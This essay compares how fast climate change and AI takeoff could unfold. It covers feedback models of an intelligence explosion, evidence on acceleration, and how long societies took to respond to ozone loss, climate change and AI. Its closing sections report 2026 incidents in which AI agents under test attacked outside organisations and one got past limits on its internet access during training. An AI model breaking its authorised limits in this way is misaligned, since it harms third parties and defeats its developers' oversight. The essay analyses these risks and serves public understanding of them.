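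Termination shock speeds up warming without adding much to the final temperature. A world that stopped artificial cooling would end up about as hot as if it had never started. The shock therefore comes close to isolating the effect of speed, which other comparisons between climate and AI mix up with the size of the harm. If 4.5°C of warming came over ten years instead of a century, farmers couldn't wait for new crop varieties, and governments couldn't rebuild water supplies in time. Many more people would probably die. But the same cool regions would remain in both cases, so survivors would still have somewhere to go.

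Even after decades of artificial cooling and rising emissions, a severe warming shock would happen only if something stopped the whole programme and prevented anyone from restarting it. The cooling particles take a year or more to fall out of the upper atmosphere, so a short interruption would do little harm. Kemp regards this kind of cooling as the cheapest way to intervene in the climate. The low cost makes it more likely that someone will start it, but should also make it easier for another country to take over.

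According to Kemp, artificial cooling could make the most likely outcomes less severe than they would be under unchecked warming, but it would make the worst outcomes more extreme. A risk assessment he cites found no clear way for the cooling itself to cause an ecological catastrophe, though it couldn't rule one out. The greatest danger it identified was that a nuclear war, a pandemic or a solar storm would disable the system and expose the survivors to sudden warming.

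That makes termination shock the strongest objection to the claim that climate change is always slow, and Kemp uses it in a scenario that ends in extinction. The shock would leave people only a few years to respond, but they would have had decades beforehand to cut emissions and reduce their dependence on the particles. Any event that stopped every capable country from restarting the cooling would already be a global catastrophe, so it would be hard to say how much of the resulting extinction risk was due to the climate.

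## How fast AI capabilities could rise

The fastest forecasts of AI progress depend on a feedback loop. AI systems already help with AI research, and better systems should be able to help more. If the faster research then produces even better systems, progress could keep accelerating until years of progress happen in months, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. Whether this could happen depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out and how much of the research has to wait for computers, experiments and factories.

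### What counts as a fast takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length into fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was highly likely. These ranges roughly correspond to different levels of possible response. A government can't pass a law in a few hours, but it could improvise emergency measures in a few months, and over several decades it could set up new institutions and learn from their mistakes.

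In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Suppose output stands at 100 in 2030. The takeoff is slow if output reaches 200 in 2034 and 400 in 2035. It is fast if output grows at an ordinary 3% a year to about 113 in 2034 and then doubles to 226 in 2035.

Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles in four years, would be far faster than warming. Output would grow by about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now takes more than twenty years to double. Over the same four years, burning fossil fuels at the current rate would warm the world by about 0.07°C. People who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow or fast may therefore agree that it will change the world much faster than warming does.

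A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would come with a warning, because an economy that doubled in four years would be hard to overlook. Yudkowsky doubts we would get that warning. He expects world output to grow at about its usual rate until an AI system kills everyone, because regulation and slow adoption would stop earlier systems from changing the economy much. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even if capabilities had risen steadily inside laboratories for the previous ten years.

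A gradual takeoff can also start soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longstanding believer in relatively gradual progress, but reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". He could believe this without expecting a fast takeoff, since even four years would leave little time to prepare.

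### The feedback loop in numbers

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the explosion doesn't follow if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. A simple model shows how much harder each improvement can be before the explosion stops.

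Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much AI work. Suppose AI systems do all the AI research, so doubling A also doubles the research workforce. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times A doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1−1/r).

Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, because researchers find the easier ideas first. But there are also twice as many AI researchers to do it, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^−(1−1/r), times as long as the last.

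If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers, it takes about 0.79 times as long. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.2 months and the one after that 2.5 months. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 19 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the model must stop being accurate before then.

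If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work as the one before and 1.35 times as long, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 4.0, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | About 18 years |
| 1.0 | Same length | 4.0, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 40 months |
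| 1.5 | 0.79 times | 4.0, 3.2, 2.5, 2.0 | About 17 months |

In all three cases, software becomes four times as efficient within seven to ten months. At that point, an observer would need precise measurements to know whether the next thousandfold improvement would take two years or twenty.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" like the one for an infectious disease. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can be rapid even when the number is below 1, for example because companies are spending more. A visible acceleration is therefore an unreliable warning of an explosion.

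### What the model leaves out

AI systems that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If the number of AI systems doing research rose a thousandfold but the number of computers stayed the same, most would have to wait to test their ideas.

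They might make up for some of this by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace experimental computing by looking at how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. The results were inconclusive, so it is still unclear how much limited computing would slow an intelligence explosion.

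Even a small part of the work can limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with researchers spending 90 days writing code and analysing results and 10 days waiting for a system to train. If AI cuts the 90 days to almost nothing, the project still takes at least 10 days, so it goes at most ten times as fast unless training is shortened too.

AI may also be good at improving only some kinds of software. If training a system involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only one, the total cost can't fall by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls because of the part AI can't improve.

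New algorithms might also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that past improvements in algorithms have helped large systems much more than small ones. If that is true of algorithms in general, a burst of new ideas would do little until companies had built more data centres. But researchers may have looked for methods that suited large systems because they expected their computers to keep growing, and they might look for different methods if that growth stopped.

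Some of these delays are physical. A company needs chips, buildings and electricity to expand its computing power, and chip factories depend on specialised machines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that feedback loops in AI research vary widely in length. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but improving how companies train new systems takes months, and designing the next generation of chip-making machines could take decades. The shortest loops repeat most often but probably run out of improvements soonest.

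Ord proves that AI capabilities can't become infinite within a finite time unless the time needed for each round of AI improving AI shrinks towards zero. He considers this very unlikely, because training and testing always take some time. He thinks a more plausible intelligence explosion would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth, and finally level off.

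A minimum time for each trip round the loop rules out infinite growth, but it gives governments much more time only if the minimum is long. Suppose r is 1.5 and each trip doubles A. With no minimum, ten doublings take about 17.5 months. If each trip takes at least a month, they take about 18.5 months, only a month more. If each trip takes at least three months, they take about 31 months.

### Davidson's forecasts and Thorstad's objections

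Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, combined feedback and bottlenecks in one of the first detailed models of takeoff. It estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. Davidson thought training the more capable AI might take anywhere from ten to a billion times as much computing power, after allowing for better software, and that about ten thousand times as much was most likely. Rising investment and AI's help with research would close this gap.

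His best guess was that it would take about three years, and that AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work would follow one to twelve months later. This was meant to be the gradual view. The estimate covered only what AI would be able to do, and organisations would need more time to adopt it.

The model had dozens of uncertain inputs. Davidson guessed how strong the bottlenecks would be by looking at other industries, and a strong enough bottleneck prevented the explosion. He also expected the rush of investment to begin around 2034, but it began much earlier, so the model's dates, including its median of 2043 for human-level AI, now look too late. The three-year estimate could still be right, because a takeoff can start earlier than expected and last just as long.

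Davidson later worked at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In 2025, he and Daniel Eth examined whether better software could produce an intelligence explosion without more chips. One possibility was that AI would find ways to train its successors faster, so that each generation arrived sooner than the last. According to Ord, they didn't think this acceleration could continue indefinitely.

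In 2026, Davidson and three economists added feedback through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. These loops could sustain an acceleration even if software improvements alone couldn't, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to be slower.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary needs extraordinary evidence, and that forecasters have far too little.

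He warns that rapid growth often stops. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026. Growth then slowed, and later projections had the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so companies needed far more effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years.

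Chip research has become much less productive, but that doesn't rule out an explosion. Research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same years. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of the result, so r in the simple model would be about 5. At that value, progress would accelerate sharply if chips could do all the research on their successors. How quickly ideas get harder to find matters more than the fact that they do, and that rate may be different for AI software.

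Thorstad's objection about performance is harder to assess. He cites research finding that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. He adds that if intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in fifty years, which many people would find hard to believe.

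Ord's paper suggests a reply to Thorstad's argument. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so when a rating rises steadily, the odds rise exponentially. Both the rating and the odds describe the improvement correctly, and neither is clearly the right measure of intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it also weakens any argument that treats a steep curve as evidence of an intelligence explosion.

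Thorstad argues more convincingly that there is little evidence high returns would last. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that small differences in design ability can have huge effects, since Alan Turing could help invent the computer and an average person couldn't. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it can't show what would happen after many rounds of self-improvement.

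His objections are strongest against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe obstacle to AI that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. That might be enough to make a system dangerous. If four or five doublings could take AI from manageable to uncontrollable, they could happen long before returns fell much.

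### Signs of acceleration so far

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop is already strong enough to keep speeding itself up. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. In their model, an acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

- the returns to research
- the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index
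- the number of points gained for a given proportional improvement in software

They put the returns to research at about 1, because software efficiency and the resources for research have both roughly tripled every year. In the simple model, doublings get shorter if this number is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. They put the last number at about 6.5, so the product would exceed 1 only if each extra point on the index increased research productivity by at least 15%.

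Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual increase by comparing two of Anthropic's systems. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold of 15%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

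Different inputs could easily change this result, though. One estimate they cite is that software becomes ten times as efficient each year, counting every stage of development. If that is right and research resources still triple, the returns to research are about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, so even a 9% gain would be enough. But research resources may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would imply lower returns. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

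Cunningham and Whitfill wrote in a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, that they couldn't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". They expect the productivity gain from each extra point of capability to rise as AI gets better at research. They also found many reasons why an acceleration might not last, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

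In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This increase might not have made research much faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 74% at their old pace, the work would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if AI also helped people with the rest, or did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

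Other measures have the same weakness. Cunningham and colleagues take two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The first is the amount of code each engineer added per day, which rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The second, a comparison of research decisions, is more informative. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview system made better choices than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its systems from the previous year. This suggests that AI is improving at deciding what to try, which many people had expected to remain a human strength.

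AI results on a real research problem were less impressive. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work to speed it up by another 1%, most of it on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest when METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the already highly optimised program.

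The technology writer Ramez Naam also sees little sign of an intelligence explosion. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI may be getting better at the parts of research that are easy to test without getting much better at research as a whole.

AI capabilities have risen faster in recent years by METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A later correction reduced the values for recent systems by up to 20%.

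The time horizon is becoming less useful just when detecting an acceleration would matter most. The longest tasks in the test take a person about 16 hours, so METR can't reliably measure systems with longer time horizons. Adding longer tasks wouldn't solve everything. Ord notes that the time horizon would become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at these kinds of tasks, even if it still couldn't learn from experience or have original ideas.

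Forecasts vary widely. In a study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that effective computing power, which counts improvements in both hardware and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave an 8% chance. Both forecasts came before the evidence from 2026. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the earlier ones, because such a system could exist without effective computing power growing three times as fast.

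In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for government action on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that fully automating AI R&D could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced AI. It says that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks, but that these obstacles or a shortage of hardware could still slow or prevent an explosion.

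This is compatible with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, which estimates how strong the loop is now, while people still do most of the research. The September paper is mainly about what could happen once they no longer do. So far, a self-sustaining acceleration looks unproven but quite possible within a few years, and the evidence gives little basis for a precise probability.

Local opposition to data centres could also slow progress. It stopped at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition would matter much less if better software could improve AI without ever more computing power.

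### From rapid progress to catastrophe

Even an intelligence explosion wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe, because its wider effects would depend on adoption, as *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* notes. Several more things would have to go wrong for a rapid rise in capabilities to lead to extinction.

The acceleration would have to include dangerous abilities to bring on a catastrophe quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is likely to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. AI might become superhuman at designing algorithms while making slow progress at persuading people or running a factory. This is only partly reassuring, because breaking into computers is also easy to check. An attacker knows at once whether an attempt has worked.

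For a catastrophe to happen, someone would also have to use the system for great harm, or the system would have to pursue harmful goals of its own and escape control. Faster progress would give developers less practice before Yudkowsky's critical try, though it doesn't cause a system to have harmful goals.

The simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose r is 1.5 and a company releases a new system every three months. At first, each release's software is about 1.7 times as efficient as the previous release's. By the end of the ten doublings, the gain from one release to the next could be about 16 times. The company would be testing systems as often as before, but it would learn much less from each test about the next system.

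Safety researchers could also use AI to speed up their work. If safety and capabilities both progressed ten times as fast, a fast takeoff might allow as much safety research as a slow one. Ord thinks capabilities would probably benefit more, and that company deliberation and public understanding would fall behind. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about institutions, which were designed for much slower change. Legislators, for example, would still have to decide whether they wanted a law that AI had drafted in seconds.

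AI could cause a catastrophe even if people kept control of it. The September paper warns that a small lead in AI could become decisive for one company or country, and that even the prospect of this could provoke international conflict. A government that expected to fall hopelessly behind within a year might attack its rival while it still could. The expectation of a fast takeoff could therefore cause a disaster even if the takeoff never happened.

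Finally, the harm would have to spread through the physical world and reach people everywhere. A system can copy itself to another computer in minutes, but it can't build a factory or an army of robots that quickly. The September paper acknowledges that some technological breakthroughs could take time to put into practice because people would have to build supply chains first. People might have months or years to notice and stop a system that needed new industry to carry out its plans, but they would have much less time if it could do enough damage through existing computers, laboratories and human helpers.

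## How long societies have taken to respond

Months or years of warning about a dangerous AI system would help only if people could act in that time. The best evidence of whether they could is how long societies have taken to respond in the past. Governments have dealt with ozone loss, spent decades on climate change and begun to respond to AI. For each, the dates to compare are the first credible warning, the first binding rule and the first measured effect.

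### Ozone

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in many spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they drift upward until ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

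The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had observed CFCs thinning the ozone layer, and a few other countries passed similar rules. World production fell for several years, then rose again as demand grew for other uses of CFCs.

In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this ozone hole. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

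Even with CFC production halved, chlorine would still have entered the upper atmosphere faster than it left. But the Montreal Protocol required governments to review the science regularly, and they used the reviews to tighten the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for rich countries. Poorer countries had until 2010 and received money to help them switch.

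Chlorine from these gases peaked in the lower atmosphere around 1993. In 2016, Susan Solomon and colleagues reported in *Science* that the Antarctic ozone layer had begun to heal. The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projects that ozone there will return to its 1980 level around 2066. Counting from the warning, the treaty took 13 years, and full recovery will probably take about 92.

It helped governments limit CFCs that a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's supply, with the American company DuPont alone making about a quarter. These companies could also make substitutes, so a ban would end one market for them but create another. DuPont backed international limits in 1986, partly because it expected regulation at home and wanted its foreign competitors to face the same rules.

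The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared the ozone and climate treaties in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He argued that the American government expected the benefits of cutting CFCs to far exceed the costs for Americans, even if no other country acted. It didn't expect the same from cutting greenhouse gases. He concluded that the Montreal Protocol succeeded largely because the cuts it required were already in the interest of the United States, the most important country.

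### Climate

President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers warned about carbon dioxide in 1965. In 1979, a US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first official estimate of climate sensitivity that lasted, 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The foreword to its report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 and adopted a climate convention in 1992. The convention committed them to prevent dangerous interference with the climate but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits, requiring rich countries to cut emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. It came into force only in 2005, 26 years after the Charney report. The United States never ratified it, and it didn't require China or India to make cuts.

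The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead legally requires every country to submit a pledge and update it every five years, but countries face no penalty for missing their pledges. The United States has since left the agreement.

By the simplest measure, annual emissions, the response has failed. *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026* (Ritchie and Rosado, 2026) shows annual fossil fuel emissions rising from about 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1960 to a projected 38.2 billion in 2026. Total greenhouse gas emissions, which include methane and other gases, reached the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) Emissions Gap Report published in October 2026.

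Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil fuel emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026. This is partly because solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and partly because the war in Iran disrupted oil supplies. Financial Express' *Global CO2 emissions to drop 0.4% this year* (2026) lists similar dips in 1974, 1981, 1992, 1998 and 2009, and emissions rose again after each one. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the scientists behind the new estimate, expects another rebound "when the oil tensions go away", according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Emissions from deforestation and peat fires will probably more than offset this year's fall.

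Emissions growth has slowed, though. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that greenhouse gas emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and 0.8% a year since 2016. Emissions would double in about 41 years at the first rate and about 87 years at the second. This effect is measurable but falls far short of what the Paris target requires. UNEP estimates that countries would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to limit peak warming to 1.7°C or 1.8°C and return to 1.5°C by 2100. Their current pledges, if all were kept, would cut emissions by 11% to 15%.

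### Where the lower forecasts came from

Forecasts of warming in 2100 suggest a more successful response. People often say these forecasts have fallen from about 4°C to about 2.6°C since the Paris Agreement, though both numbers should be interpreted carefully.

Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the world was on course for around 4°C of warming when countries signed the agreement. But Climate Action Tracker's *Historical Progress*, a record kept by two research groups that assess government policies, puts the 2015 forecast at 3.6°C. Skeptical Science says most estimates fifteen years ago were closer to 3.5°C or 4°C. The starting point is therefore uncertain by about half a degree, which is a large part of the improvement people want to explain.

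If governments continue with their present policies, UNEP now expects up to 2.8°C of warming and Climate Action Tracker expects 2.7°C. Both expect 2.6°C if governments do more than they are doing now and meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035, and about 2.1°C if they also keep their long-term promises.

Changes of a tenth of a degree in projected warming from one year to the next are very weak evidence of whether governments are responding, because they can come from new methods or data. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) lowered its estimate for current policies from 2.7°C to 2.6°C, largely because of a new method for projecting China's emissions. The next *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) raised it back to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated data. UNEP's estimate for current policies fell from 3.1°C to 2.8°C in 2025, and PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report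 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of that drop to changes in method.

Climate Action Tracker's warming estimate fell by 0.9°C between 2015 and 2021 and has hardly changed since. Some governments have adopted new policies in the past five years, while others have cancelled theirs. The gap between pledges and policies also seemed to shrink in the 2026 Emissions Gap Report, but Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) explains that this was largely because UNEP stopped counting the pledge that the United States had abandoned.

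Some of the apparent fall in projected warming since the early 2010s came from correcting unrealistic scenarios rather than from real progress. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) tried to separate the two in *On the death of RCP8.5*. Many people mistook RCP8.5, which implied about 4.5°C of warming by 2100, for the most likely future without climate policy, but it was close to the top of the range. The average across all the scenarios without new policies was about 3.5°C, compared with about 2.8°C under current policies.

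On these figures, expected warming is 1.7°C lower than under RCP8.5. Choosing a more realistic starting point accounts for 1°C of the difference, and policy and technology account for 0.7°C. The 0.7°C figure may be slightly too low, because researchers ran many of the scenarios after clean energy had begun to get cheaper. It also depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Still, it is reasonably close to Climate Action Tracker's 0.9°C, so a real improvement of between 0.5°C and 1°C seems likely.

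Hausfather and his co-authors don't try to divide the 0.7°C between policy and technology, because each depended on the other. Solar power is cheap partly because of policy, even where people now buy it only for its price. Bell Labs developed early solar cells in the 1950s, and the US government paid for more research in the 1970s. Germany and Japan subsidised solar panels in the 1990s and 2000s, and China later invested heavily in making and installing them.

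Not all of that policy was a response to warming, though. Bell Labs wasn't trying to protect the climate, and governments in the 1970s worried more about oil supplies. Societies were lucky that research started for other reasons was useful when they needed it. More direct evidence for climate policy comes from UNEP, which reviewed more than 220 policies and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026). Solar capacity has also grown seven times as fast as people expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

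The rising emissions and the falling forecasts are compatible. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 expected annual emissions to rise from 50 billion tonnes to 90 billion by 2100, and now expects them to rise to 58 billion and then fall slowly. Emissions have risen since 2015, but the forecast for 2100 is much lower because it includes what societies will probably do as well as what they have done. Forecasts matter more for extinction, because the danger comes from very high temperatures that are still far off, but a government can make a forecast wrong by changing its policies.

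The range around the forecast has also moved down. The committee that designs emissions scenarios for the IPCC has lowered its worst case for 2100 from 4.5°C to 3.5°C (Euronews, 2026). Hausfather and colleagues give about a 2% chance of 4°C or more by 2100 under current policies. If governments reversed their policies and clean technology spread more slowly, the central estimate would be about 3.3°C, with a range up to 4.4°C. Warming in this scenario would continue after 2100, and by 2150 it would reach about the level that RCP8.5 projected for 2100.

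### AI

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. Good and others had written about machines surpassing people decades earlier, so measuring from 2023 makes the response look faster. But this was the first time the industry's leaders had publicly agreed about the danger.

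Molina and Rowland described a chemical process that other scientists could test. The 2023 statement instead relied on the authority of the people who signed it, and didn't explain how extinction would happen or what would count as evidence against it. A government that accepted the statement would still have had to decide what to regulate.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, mainly to regulate uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. The Act came into force in August 2024, its rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

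That is a little over five years from proposal to enforcement, and a little over three from the extinction statement. Other parts will take longer. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that a July 2026 law postponed the duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so the delay matters less for extinction than it may seem.

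The United States introduced a binding rule on AI within months of a warning and revoked it fifteen months later. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

The dates from the summer and autumn of 2026 are much closer together:

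- **11–13 July:** AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and began to contain them.
- **18 August:** OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- **31 August:** Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.
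- **3 September:** OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time.
- **20 September:** An OpenAI agent got past restrictions on its internet access during training. By 25 September, the company had paused most work on its most capable models.
- **25 September:** The United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on advanced AI.
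- **29 September:** Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of its August pauses, and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). News agencies disagree about why OpenAI paused again in September. Press Trust of India linked the pause to the incident on 20 September, and the Associated Press to incidents during the summer in which agents probed American government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

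The White House accord covers companies' internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee responsible for safety, but nobody can enforce it in court. Gizmodo (2026) reported that in early October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The Chinese and American governments were to hold their next exchange by November. New York's RAISE Act, a binding state law for developers of advanced AI, takes effect in January 2027.

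### Whether 2026 brought a warning shot

A warning shot is a limited, visible accident or misuse that alerts societies before a larger one. People who expect a fast takeoff see some hope in this, because a small disaster caused by an AI system might lead governments to take steps within months that years of argument hadn't persuaded them to take.

A small accident can help people prepare for a larger danger only if they learn about it, understand what caused it, and still have time to act. It also has to resemble the larger danger closely enough to teach them something useful. But a small accident can mislead people too. If a company fixes the fault that caused it and nothing else goes wrong for a year, the public may wrongly conclude that the larger danger is under control.

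The ozone hole's role in the Montreal Protocol is less clear than the dates suggest, though it is often cited as a successful warning shot. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the hole had little direct influence on the talks, because scientists hadn't yet established its cause. They did so only around the time countries signed the treaty, and governments had been negotiating since the early 1980s. The hole did alarm the public, and proof of its cause probably helped governments agree on the much stricter rules of 1990 and 1992.

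The 2026 incidents resembled a warning shot in some ways. They were public, they harmed real organisations, and the companies traced them to their own systems within days or weeks. They were also somewhat relevant to the loss of control that Yudkowsky and others fear, because the systems acted outside the limits people had set. But they did far less damage than a catastrophe would, and they don't establish that any system had the goals or the ability to cause one.

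Company leaders changed what they said. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

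Governments changed less. The accord was voluntary, and on the day he signed it, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. The channel with China may prove useful in a crisis, but so far it is only an agreement to talk. The European Union's enforcement powers took effect three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, on a date lawmakers had set years earlier. Regulators in the United States were also investigating AI companies, but *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

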